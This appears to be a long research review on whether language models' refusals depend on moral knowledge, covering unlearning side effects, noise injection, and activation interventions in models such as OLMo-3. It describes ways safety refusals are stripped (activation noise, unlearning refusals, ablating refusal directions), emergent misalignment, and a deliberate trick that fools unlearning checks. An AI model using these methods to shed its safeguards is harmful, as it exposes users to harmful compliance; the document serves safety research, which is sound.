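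Stopping in time can still leave a damaged model, because the rule detects damage only when the loss on biology text exceeds what a complete lack of biology knowledge would cause. A model that has lost half of its biology and some of its grammar can have the same loss on that text as one that has lost all of its biology and nothing else.

### Knowledge holes

Researchers usually check for collateral damage with a few general benchmarks. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for losses that these benchmarks miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set does not contain the answer.

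The study tested four unlearning methods on chat models with 7 billion parameters. Three of them, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, unlearned 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. The fourth, RMU, unlearned hazardous biology. To check for damage to related harmless knowledge, the study used another language model to write harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. For example, a bomb recipe that contains the word "mix" might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. A language model then graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. The original models never scored 1 on these questions.

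The table compares the results with two general benchmarks, MMLU and MT-Bench, which grades written answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

| Method | Nearby questions scoring 1 after unlearning | MMLU, before and after | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 53.5%, 51.2% | 6.70, 5.08 |
| GAKL | 75.2% | 53.5%, 51.6% | 6.70, 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 31.7% | 53.5%, 53.6% | 6.70, 6.04 |
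| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% | 7.26, 6.96 |

MMLU scores barely changed, even for the model that failed on three quarters of the nearby questions. MT-Bench scores showed more of the damage, probably because the model has to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. Ko and colleagues describe the benchmark changes as modest, but a fall from 6.70 to 5.08 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale is substantial.

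The 75.2% is a real failure rate, since the researchers wrote the questions without looking at how the unlearned models behaved. But it is the worst of the four results, and it applies only to questions built from the forget set's keywords. In a second experiment with LLMU, the researchers updated all of the model's parameters at a lower learning rate, instead of training a small set of added parameters as in the main experiments. Only about 24% of answers to nearby questions then scored 1, and the MT-Bench score stayed near its original level. The average score for nearby questions varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 2 points.

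Their most striking figure, 98.7%, comes from questions selected for making the unlearned model fail, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would fail in ordinary use. To find failures farther from the target, Ko and colleagues trained a language model to write questions and rewarded it most when a valid question drew gibberish from the unlearned model. They kept only the questions that earned the top reward. After filtering, 75 were left for RMU, and the unlearned model scored 1 on 74 of them. The result does show that such questions exist and that a search can find them.

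For RMU, most of these questions were still about viruses, vaccines and related subjects. For the other three methods, they covered cooking, history and entertainment. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, the GAKL model repeated the word "here" over and over. The LLMU model often wrote readable sentences on the wrong subject, and answered a question about healthy teeth with a remark about raw fish. On the questions found by the search, its answers averaged 2.69 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.07 for relevance. Screening an unlearned model's output for gibberish would therefore miss part of the damage. An experiment on refusals also needs a separate category for irrelevant replies to harmful requests, because they are neither refusals nor compliance.

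### The last few percent

Ko and colleagues also tested the LLMU model at three points during unlearning. The second column shows how often a classifier judged the model's replies to the forget set to be harmful.

| Training step | Harmful replies | Average score on nearby questions | Nearby questions scoring 1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54% | 7.16 | 0% | 6.50 |
| 600 | 4% | 7.01 | 0.6% | 6.32 |
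| 740 | 0% | 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.08 |

Between steps 400 and 600, harmful replies fell by 50 percentage points, while the score on nearby questions hardly dropped. Removing the last 4% halved that score. This final drop in harmful replies may not reflect more forgetting, because a model that writes gibberish also gives no harmful replies.

An experimenter who insists on complete removal could therefore do most of the damage at the very end. Testing refusals at several points during unlearning would help expose this. Damage is a weaker explanation for the loss of refusals if they disappear along with the moral knowledge while the model still answers nearby questions well, and a more natural one if they survive until those answers collapse. The model still had some damage at step 600, where the search for bad questions succeeded and the answers to those questions averaged 1.27.

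To repair the LLMU model, the researchers trained it on good answers to the questions it had failed. Its score on nearby questions recovered to more than 7, but harmful replies also returned, to 10% with one training objective and 90% with another, and a new search found more questions it failed. Restoring general competence after removing moral knowledge may likewise bring back some of the moral knowledge.

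### From near subjects to distant ones

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage declines with distance from the target. They grouped Wikipedia passages into ten subjects by text similarity, then drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. After unlearning each set, they measured perplexity on the set itself, on other passages about the same subject, and on the other subjects. They used three unlearning methods and two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

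For every model and method, damage was greatest on the forget set and smallest on other subjects, though it did not disappear there. For the Llama model under gradient ascent, average perplexity rose by a factor of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same subject and 2.42 on other subjects. Converting these averages to losses gives increases of roughly 1.65, 1.34 and 0.88 nats, so loss rose more than half as much on other subjects as on the text the researchers were trying to remove. This version of gradient ascent doesn't train on a retain set. The two gentler methods raised perplexity by a factor of at most 1.65, even on the forget set.

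Perplexity can rise without much effect on what a model can do, so Su and colleagues also gave the Llama model multiple-choice questions about the passages:

| Questions about | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| The same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The loss on other subjects gives a rough baseline for general damage. If general damage accounts for 2.9 of the 9.3 points lost on the forget set, targeted forgetting accounts for only about 6.4. This assumes that general damage affects all subjects equally, which is doubtful because damage is greater nearer the target. Using the loss within the same subject as the baseline instead leaves 5.7 points. The researchers tested only one model and one method, and they do not treat the result as a general validation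 of perplexity. They also warn that a model's refusals could change while its perplexity stays the same.

They then tried to predict the damage before unlearning. They represented each passage by a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and averaged these lists over each set. The distance between the forget set's average and the test set's average was the strongest single predictor, and damage was greater when the two were close. For the Llama model, predictions based only on this distance and closely related measures had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.60 with the actual damage, depending on the unlearning method.

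These results suggest that moral knowledge will be hard to remove without damaging other knowledge. Biology has dedicated articles, but people write about harm, fairness and promises in news reports, novels, legal rulings and advice columns. A forget set that covers moral knowledge will be close to much other text, so unlearning it will put most of what the model knows at risk.

Experiments on aligned behavior measure refusals on harmful requests, which are likely to resemble the forget set more than general benchmark questions do. Damage is therefore likely to be worst on the prompts where researchers count refusals. A random-removal control could miss this because random removal isn't expected to concentrate damage on those prompts. A better check is to give the model harmless tasks on the same subjects, such as summarizing a news story about a poisoning or translating the harmful request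 into French. If the model can do these, it can at least still read the request and follow an instruction about it.

### Small losses on general tests

Tests don't always show much damage from unlearning. Tang and Khanna tested instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They compared a model unlearned with an existing method, SimNPO, with one that had also undergone their separation training. By the strict count, the first followed every instruction in 48.2% of prompts and the second in 48.6%. A more lenient count gave 57.5% and 55.5%. Across these and other tests, which covered mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the two models differed by no more than about 1.2 standard errors wherever a standard error could be calculated.

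The comparison suggests that separation training adds little damage. It doesn't show how much damage the unlearning did, since both models had undergone it and there is no IFEval score from before. The unlearning also targeted only a few hundred questions about fictional authors. But the separated model's answers to those questions had broken down. A classifier that detects gibberish gave them an average probability of 0.585 of being clean text, against 0.868 without separation training. On average, the most frequent four-token sequence made up 47% of the sequences in an answer, compared with 6% before. Neither model refused any question from the forget set. So a model can follow instructions as well as its counterpart on a general test and still produce degenerate text on the questions it was trained to forget.

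General tests can also miss a loss in the ability to learn. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) compare scores before and after unlearning for four methods. A Llama model on TOFU had a general utility score of 91.5 before unlearning and between 90.0 and 92.9 afterward, and three of the four methods appeared to improve the model slightly. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each model to classify news articles. The original reached 86.7% accuracy, while the unlearned models reached only 79.7% to 83.5%.

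If a restoration test returns the moral knowledge through further training and refusals don't recover, the model may simply have become worse at learning. Supplying the knowledge in the prompt avoids this problem, though the model still has to be able to use it.

### A model retrained without the target

These comparisons leave open what a cleanly unlearned model would look like. The usual answer is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set. It has never had the target knowledge, and no removal has damaged it. Retraining a large model this way is rarely affordable, which is why unlearning exists. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built such references for nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and used them to evaluate the tests themselves.

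They first trained each model on ordinary text mixed with invented facts, some to forget later and some to keep. They then repeated the same training from the original model, leaving out the facts to forget. The facts to keep are important because they stop a researcher from getting a perfect result by going back to the original model, which would erase those facts too.

Retraining is a noisy standard. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt a reference from independent draws, the 90th percentile of the shifts in loss on individual facts ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats, depending on the model family. Shifts of that size change a probability by a factor of about 2.3 to 19. A single retrained model is one of many possible results, so a small gap between it and an unlearned model may be noise.

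Fixed pass marks also worked poorly. The researchers had planned to approve an unlearned model if it passed a test for leftover knowledge and stayed within fixed limits on two measures of damage. The retrained reference passed all three in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed. The limits were unrealistic, since even the model that had learned all the facts and forgotten none exceeded the limit on damage to knowledge it should keep in 41 of the 45. A threshold for acceptable damage therefore needs to be checked against a model known to be undamaged.

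Researchers commonly compare an unlearned model with the retrained reference on the wordings used in training, which can also give incomplete removal a good score. Yang and Yeung rephrased the facts and found that models with good scores still retained them. The models' loss on the new wordings averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, equivalent to a probability about 17 times as high. A manipulation check for moral knowledge should likewise use stories and phrasings that were not used in the unlearning.

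New wordings are not always enough. In one test, the researchers left a model's knowledge intact and only lowered the scores of the answer tokens by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every check that didn't involve further training. The researchers did this deliberately to fool the checks, but an ordinary unlearning method might also suppress answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

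The hardest problem with unlearning moral knowledge is that a model can infer what researchers left out. On TOFU, the reference model retrained without the forgotten authors had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on questions about them, compared with about 8 on unfamiliar questions, because the style of the remaining examples made many answers easy to guess. Moral knowledge is probably much easier to infer than facts about an invented author. Even if no sentence in its training data called cruelty wrong, a model could learn a lot from stories in which people hide what they have done, apologize or take revenge. The retrained model might still tell right from wrong rather well, and the stopping rule would then allow very little unlearning.

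If researchers could build a good reference, it would supply a useful quantity. In the earlier notation, its refusal rate is B(0,1), the rate for a model without the value knowledge but with its general competence intact. The raw drop in refusals then splits in the opposite order:

B(1,1) − B(0,0) = [B(1,1) − B(0,1)] + [B(0,1) − B(0,0)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the knowledge in an undamaged model, and the second is the further effect of the damage. Matching models on utility is meant to estimate B(1,0) instead, so each approach could be used to check the other.

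However, the retrained model would also need its own chat training, since a model trained only to predict text has no policy of refusing. Without moral knowledge to build on, it might learn during that training to refuse in another way, such as by reacting to particular words. Its refusals would then show that a model can learn to refuse without moral knowledge, but the original model might still have relied on that knowledge.

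## Refusals lost when no knowledge was removed

A model can also lose its refusals when researchers have not tried to remove any knowledge. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random noise to the activations of chat models and gave them harmful requests that such models usually refuse. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, labeled each reply safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over 12 runs.

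| Model | Without noise | Highest average under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 6% | 26% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 12% | 26% |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 30% | 35% |

Shahani and Scheutz's abstract gives the rise as up to 27%, but their detailed results show increases of about 30 percentage points for the two Llama models. They acknowledge that Llama Guard 2 may label incoherent text as harmful. To limit this, they used only conditions in which the models still wrote readable text, and they checked replies by hand. So at least some of the increase is probably real compliance with harmful requests. For Qwen2, the rate fell from 26% to 19% under the strongest noise, perhaps because its text was becoming incoherent.

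Qwen2.5, by contrast, went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output as the noise increased, and the researchers found no level in between at which it gave harmful answers. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewarded Qwen2.5 for harmless replies, had ingrained its refusals more deeply. This is only a hypothesis, because Qwen2.5 also differed from Qwen2 in other ways, including being trained on much more text. But if Qwen2.5 generally breaks down before it complies with harmful requests, a fluent harmful answer after a targeted removal would be harder to explain by random disturbance.

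Disturbances other than noise in the activations can also weaken refusals. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that standard safety training can be fragile under noise in the weights and under quantization, which stores the weights less precisely.

Random noise may damage moral knowledge along with everything else. Shahani and Scheutz did not test whether the disturbed models could still tell right from wrong, so losing that ability may explain part of the effect. Still, their results show that random noise can turn refusals into harmful answers without targeting moral knowledge.

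### Did reasoning survive the noise?

Shahani and Scheutz also conclude that the models' chain-of-thought reasoning stayed largely intact. If so, the noise would have damaged refusals selectively, and general damage would be a poor explanation for their loss. They tested reasoning on 15 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, with a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a larger reasoning model.

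Without noise, the model solved 4 of the 15 problems. On average, it solved 3.2 to 4.2 under the three weakest noise levels and 0.8 to 1.8 under the three strongest. In a second version of the test, the researchers gave the model a partly wrong solution to continue. Over five runs, its correct answers fell from 15 out of 75 without noise to 3 under the strongest noise.

The claim that reasoning survived mainly concerns the form of the solutions. Most still set up equations, applied formulas and followed a sensible order, and the researchers attribute many failures to local arithmetic slips. But a model can keep the outline of an argument and still reach the wrong answer. The number of unfinished solutions also rose from 10 to 12.6 out of 15 under the strongest noise.

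Even a stable score would not have shown a dissociation, because the researchers measured refusals and reasoning in different models. The model in the mathematics test gave harmful answers 71% of the time without noise, so it had few refusals to lose. Showing a dissociation would require one model that, under the same noise, stops refusing but still solves the problems it could solve before.

The reasoning model and the Llama-3.1 chat model can be roughly compared because they have the same architecture and the researchers tested both at some of the same noise levels. At one of these levels, the chat model's rate of harmful answers was 1.8%, barely above its usual 1%, while the reasoning model's mathematics score had already dropped from 4 problems to 1.8. If anything, reasoning failed before refusal did as noise increased. This doesn't mean reasoning is more fragile in general, because a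 competition solution is much longer than a refusal and one mistake can ruin it.

Another of their experiments is evidence against selective damage. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on grade-school math problems, then tested it under the same range of noise that had weakened refusals in the chat version of the model. Its math performance declined too. Training for longer or on more varied examples didn't make it more resistant to strong noise. Behavior learned in fine-tuning may therefore be fragile whatever its content, in which case the loss of refusals is weak evidence about a model's values.

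### What replaces a refusal

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily do what the user asked. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined what models disturbed by noise wrote instead of refusals. A looped language model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. In some of these models, the prompt enters only once, at the start, so noise can corrupt the model's only record of it.

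Ouro-1.4B, one of these models, refused 73% of 300 safety prompts without noise and 24% with it. The proportion of broken replies rose from 2% to 29%. The researchers then read 73 replies that stayed on topic but contained no refusal:

| What the reply did | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Followed the harmful request | 12 |
| Answered a different, harmless request | 24 |
| Began reasoning but reached no conclusion | 25 |
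| Played a role without harmful content | 5 |
| Other, such as repeating the prompt | 7 |

Many of the 24 harmless replies answered the prompt as if one word in it were different. Refusals fell by 49 percentage points, but only 12 of the 300 replies (4%) complied with the harmful request. The true figure could be higher because the researchers cut replies off at 128 tokens, and some of the 25 unfinished replies might have gone on to comply. If all 25 had, the total would be about 12%, still far less than the drop in refusals.

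Stronger noise removed nearly all refusals from the models that receive the prompt once. Instead of refusing, these models wrote broken text or fluent text about something else, such as mathematics or computer code. If judged only by missing refusals, they would rank as the worst-behaved models in the study, though their replies were generally not harmful.

The looped models that receive the prompt again on every pass kept their usual refusal rates under very strong noise. This is weak evidence that their refusals are robust, because they rarely refused even without noise. Huginn, which refused most often, did so only 7% of the time.

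### Four codes for a reply

These results suggest coding replies to harmful requests in four ways:

| Code | Reply to a request to poison a neighbor's dog |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to help |
| Harmful compliance | Gives real help with the poisoning |
| Irrelevant answer | Explains how to feed the dog, or discusses chess |
| Incoherent text | Repeats a word, breaks down or writes nothing |

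Every reply gets one code, so a fall in refusals must equal the combined rise in the other three codes. If a removal lowers refusals from 95% to 40%, the 55-point difference could be 50 points of harmful compliance and 5 of gibberish, or 5 of harmful compliance and 50 of gibberish. The large rise in gibberish would be good evidence of damage but poor evidence that the model had lost a motive for avoiding harm. An increase in irrelevant answers, like those Ko and colleagues found in unlearned models, also points to damage, especially if the model misreads harmless requests too.

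The coding keeps researchers from counting a broken model as malicious, but it can't by itself show what caused harmful compliance, since the noise experiments suggest that moderate damage can also produce it.

Simple rules are not enough to apply the codes. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if one of 25 phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared near the start, and as on topic if it repeated enough words from the request. They note that a story in which a character says "I'm sorry" could be counted as a refusal. A reply that repeats the request can likewise pass for an answer. Their on-topic group included both harmful compliance and harmless misreadings, which they could tell apart only by reading the replies.

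Keyword scoring can also make a model look safer after noise is added. For one Ouro model that reasons before answering, the refusal score rose from 21% to 59% under noise. Without noise, the model usually began by discussing the request, which the keyword rules counted as on topic but not a refusal. Under noise, it often skipped the discussion and refused in one line. Researchers should let such a model finish before coding its answer. If it still reaches no answer, they should code the reply as irrelevant if it is readable and incoherent if it is not.

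A model's own confidence does not reliably reveal broken text either. When strong noise made the Ouro models write broken text, the average probability of their most likely next token rose from about 0.8 to around 0.9. Someone has to read a sample of the replies, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. The requests should also be ones where any real help would be harmful. Otherwise, a harmless role-play that the original model refused won't fit any of the four codes.

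### Unlearning that teaches a model not to refuse

Unlearning is a form of training, so it can teach a model a new disposition while removing knowledge. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious replies to unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning could have a similar effect.

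The researchers used two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For one domain at a time, they collected prompts that a model refused, then trained the model to make those refusals less likely. The forget set contained refusals, not facts about the domain, and the training needed no examples of harmful answers. They then measured refusals in seven domains.

The table gives results from the 2025 preprint *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* for unlearning refusals in a domain the researchers call safety. Each figure is the percentage of prompts refused, except in the last row, which gives MMLU accuracy.

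| Prompts | Mistral, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0, 36.6 | 98.0, 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0, 10.0 | 93.0, 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5, 39.5 | 100, 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100, 96.5 | 100, 71.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8, 16.7 | 41.7, 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0, 9.5 | 32.0, 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8, 16.7 | 35.0, 7.0 |
| Harmless requests | 42.0, 34.5 | 51.5, 10.5 |
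| MMLU accuracy | 59.1, 58.0 | 71.7, 71.5 |

Refusals fell in every domain, including ones the training had not targeted. Unlearning refusals about cybersecurity affected other domains less. It lowered Mistral's refusals in the safety domain from 94% to 64%, and Qwen's from 98% to 91%.

MMLU scores hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose a stopping point at which accuracy on a sample of MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%. Another reason to doubt that general damage explains the results is that Shahani and Scheutz found no level of noise at which a Qwen2.5 model of the same size gave harmful answers in place of refusals. But unlearning that targeted cybersecurity cut Qwen's refusals on that topic from 93% to 10% while lowering its MMLU score by only 0.2 points, so the training seems to have taught the model to stop refusing.

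It is less clear that the models became misaligned in any deeper sense. The scores count refusals, so they don't show how many of the new replies were harmful, irrelevant or incoherent. In one early attempt with Qwen, unlearning led the model to write refusals as code. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests also fell from 51.5% to 10.5%, so it may have become less likely to refuse requests of any kind.

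The spread of the effect may be related to entanglement. In one of Mistral's early layers, the activation pattern for safety overlapped with those for all the other domains, while the pattern for cybersecurity was most similar to the one for safety. This matches where refusals fell most widely, but it could be a coincidence because only two domains were unlearned.

Experiments that remove moral knowledge by unlearning have the same problem. A forget set about right and wrong will contain many sentences such as "it would be cruel to hurt the animal". Making these sentences less likely also makes the model less likely to object, and refusals consist largely of objections. The unlearning might therefore reduce refusals by training the model not to call poisoning a dog cruel, even if the model's general competence and its knowledge that this is cruel are intact.

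Mushtaq and colleagues recovered some of the lost refusals by also training the model on examples of refusals in other domains. Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity returned to their original level, but those about bias reached only 56.5%, compared with 96.5% before unlearning. Researchers testing whether refusals depend on moral knowledge can't use this method because it directly trains the behavior they want to measure.

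### Unlearning an unrelated subject

Mushtaq and colleagues compared unlearning with fine-tuning on non-refusing answers to the same kinds of prompts. The fine-tuning also reduced refusals in other domains. Both methods train a model to stop refusing, so this comparison does not show what unlearning does when its target is unrelated to refusals.

To test whether the unlearning procedure itself causes refusals to collapse, researchers can run it on an unrelated subject, such as geology. They should keep the same starting model, method, retain set and training settings, and use a forget set of the same size and format. After confirming that the model has forgotten geology, they should classify its replies to the same harmful requests. If refusals collapse here too, their collapse after the removal of moral knowledge is poor evidence that they depended on that knowledge. The same settings may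 still damage general capabilities more in one case than the other, so researchers should run each removal at several strengths and compare models with similar remaining capabilities.

Geology texts seldom contain advice about what not to do, so a second control could remove advice that has the same form as moral advice but a different subject, such as chess lessons that say "Black should not take the pawn". Suppose refusals start at 95% and fall to 40% after removing moral knowledge, to 85% after removing geology and to 60% after removing chess advice. If the three procedures did equal general damage, about 10 of the 55 points lost with moral knowledge would come from unlearning in general, another 25 from unlearning advice about what not to do, and the remaining 20 from unlearning moral content specifically.

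Even these controls may overstate how much of the collapse comes from losing moral knowledge. Su and colleagues found that unlearning does more damage near its target, and requests about poisoning a dog are closer to moral texts than to geology or chess. Unlearning veterinary medicine as a control would do more of its damage near those requests. But it might also remove knowledge of what is poisonous to dogs, so the model could fail to identify the danger even if its moral knowledge were intact.

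## Intervening on moral judgment and watching refusals

In a September 2026 preprint, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson of Distiller Labs intervened on models' moral judgment and then counted their refusals. None of the experiments so far did this. The preprint measures moral judgment and refusal in the same four open-weight chat models: OLMo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Most of the interventions are on OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1.

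### Directions and subspaces

At each layer and token, OLMo-3's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. To find a direction for moral content, Reblitz-Richardson gave the model matched sentences. In one, for example, a woman returns extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and in the other she just counts her change. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of sentence:

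d = μ_moral − μ_neutral

Once d has length one, the product d·h measures how far an activation vector h extends along it.

A subspace contains every combination of several directions, just as a tabletop contains every combination of left-right and forward-back movement. The preprint builds its moral subspace from three directions, taken from short stories about moral choices, fables, and a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. Separate moral directions seem to have something in common. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that directions for six kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for matched non-moral concepts. But what they share could be emotional charge rather than morality.

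The preprint also uses a judgment direction, the average difference between activations when the model is about to approve of an act and when it is about to disapprove. It measures this direction at the last token before the reply begins, where it also finds a refusal direction, so that it can compare the two.

### An ablation that left judgment intact

Reblitz-Richardson ablated one direction at a time in OLMo-3, then gave the model 100 harmful requests and 120 forced-choice moral questions. The controls were five random directions and a "persona" direction, which distinguishes text in an assistant's voice from neutral text.

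| Direction ablated | Harmful requests refused | Moral questions answered correctly | Changed to refusal | Changed to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74.2% | | |
| Judgment | 74% | 75.8% | 12 | 0 |
| Refusal | 78% | 75.0% | 33 | 17 |
| Persona | 63% | 72.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Random (five tests) | 62% each | 73.3% to 75.0% | 0 | 0 |

This fails the manipulation check for a removal experiment, because ablating the judgment direction did not reduce OLMo-3's ability to judge right and wrong. The model answered 91 of the 120 moral questions correctly after the ablation, compared with 89 before. Refusals went up, but the result can't show whether they would survive the loss of that ability.

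One reason may be that the ablation removed a single direction at a single layer. The model might also represent its judgment along other directions, or later layers might recompute it. In BERT, later layers recovered much of the part-of-speech information that Elazar and colleagues had removed earlier in the network.

The 12 new refusals still need an explanation. Because the experiment used the same requests before and after, only the requests that changed contribute to the uncertainty. With 12 changes out of 100, all in one direction, the standard error is

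√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.032

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 18 points, close to the 6 to 19 points the preprint reports from resampling the requests. The increase is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

The random-removal control is less convincing. Deleting one random direction out of 4,096 hardly disturbs the model, so it isn't surprising that none of the five random deletions changed any decisions. The persona direction is a better control because it has real content. Ablating it changed only one decision.

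Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether moral judgment normally affects refusal or whether the ablated direction is just close to the one for refusal. A further test could check whether the 12 requests were those OLMo-3 was closest to refusing before the ablation. Testing harmless requests would also help, since the model may have become more likely to refuse in general.

The row for the refusal direction shows why individual changes are worth reporting. The refusal rate rose by 16 points, but this was the net result of 50 changes. The 17 replies newly classed as compliance began by agreeing and then redirected the user, so they might not count as harmful compliance under the four codes described earlier. All of the changed replies were coherent.

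### Swapping activations instead of deleting them

Interchange avoids much of the damage from ablation because it replaces activations with others that the model produced itself. It needs pairs of closely matched requests that call for opposite judgments. One might ask for help embezzling from an employer, and the other for help keeping the employer's accounts honestly. The experiment has three steps:

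1. Run the model on both requests and save the activations.
2. Run it on one request again, but replace some of its activations with those from the other.
3. Measure how far the model's internal signals for refusal and moral judgment move toward their values for the other request.

A swap can also be limited to a subspace. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two requests, and P is the projection onto the chosen directions, the new activation is

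h_new = h_A + P(h_B − h_A)

The model receives the moral part of request B and keeps everything else from request A. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) extended this kind of interchange from individual neurons to subspaces, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use the same neurons for several concepts.

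Li and Janson suggest that, when researchers can construct good pairs, a swap may be the best of the earlier measures of how much a component's information matters. With a swap, researchers don't have to replace that information with zeros or an average.

But a partial swap can still produce an activation that no request would produce, so interchange can cause some spoofing too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows this with a simple example. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and all lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is √2·r from the center.

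Unlike removal, interchange leaves all the model's moral knowledge in place and changes only what its activations represent about one request. The result shows how much of the difference between two requests reaches the refusal signal through the moral subspace, but it can't show what a model without moral knowledge would do.

### Refusal and judgment in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs for the refusal measurements, 23 from an original run and 19 from a replication. The preprint expresses each result as a share of the effect of a full swap:

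R(k) = (effect of swapping k moral directions) / (effect of swapping everything)

Reblitz-Richardson took the directions in this test from the main patterns of difference between moral and neutral text, and so could use more than the original three.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on judgment | Share of the effect on refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
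| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Adding more moral directions increased the effect on judgment, but beyond the first three it changed the effect on refusal little. With all 16, the moral subspace accounted for about two thirds of the effect on judgment and a quarter of the effect on refusal. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. A single direction for harm accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as the 16 moral directions together.

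Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, not on the broader moral content the model uses for judgment. If so, failure to recognize harm would be a serious alternative to lost motivation as an explanation when a model stops refusing after knowledge removal. OLMo-3 might stop refusing if it lost the harm signal, even if it could still explain why fraud is wrong. It might also keep refusing after losing most of its moral knowledge, as long as the harm signal survived.

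In the first row, the single direction along which moral and neutral text differed most had almost no effect on judgment or refusal. A researcher who ablated it because it was the most prominent would probably remove something the model hardly uses for either.

These shares measure internal signals, not replies. OLMo-3 was also a poor model for testing how refusals track harmful intent, because when requests became gradually more harmful, it refused only about 17% of those at the most harmful level. The replication added pairs for refusal only, and the judgment figures come from one fixed set of pairs.

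### Too few pairs to settle the difference

The preprint gives no confidence interval for the difference between 0.66 and 0.24. It does give one for a related difference, based on the original three-direction subspace. At 42 pairs, the share for judgment was 0.21 higher than the share for refusal, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, so those data are compatible with no difference.

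Reblitz-Richardson argues that the pattern in the table still supports the claim, because refusal leveled off in both runs and its interval lies below the judgment figure. The refusal interval is below the judgment figure for 8 and 16 directions but not for 3, where the interval reaches 0.48 and judgment was at 0.46. The comparison also ignores the uncertainty in the judgment figure.

An experiment's minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect that it would be likely to reveal. By a common convention, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the standard error is no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. In the original run of 23 pairs, the difference was 0.18 and its interval implies a standard error of about 0.16. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the number of pairs needed is roughly

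n ≈ 23 × (2.8 × 0.16 / 0.18)² ≈ 142

This agrees with the preprint's own estimate of about 140, more than three times as many as it had.

A null result is therefore weak evidence of no effect unless the experiment could have detected an effect of the size that matters. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a companion methods paper, recommends calculating the detection limit in advance and reporting it with any negative result.

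It also warns against treating two effects as different in kind because one exceeds its limit and the other doesn't. Reblitz-Richardson did this in an early analysis of 11 pairs and concluded that refusal depended on something other than the moral subspace, but withdrew that conclusion after comparing the sizes of the effects with 23 pairs. Swapping the moral subspace did move the refusal signal, though less than a full swap did.

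Swapping the moral subspace without its harm direction moved OLMo-3's refusal signal by 0.013, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.023. The interval excludes zero, although the effect is below the detection limit of 0.024. Refusal may therefore depend slightly on moral content other than harm. But when an experiment is too small to detect an effect reliably, estimates whose intervals exclude zero tend to be exaggerated, so the true effect could be smaller.

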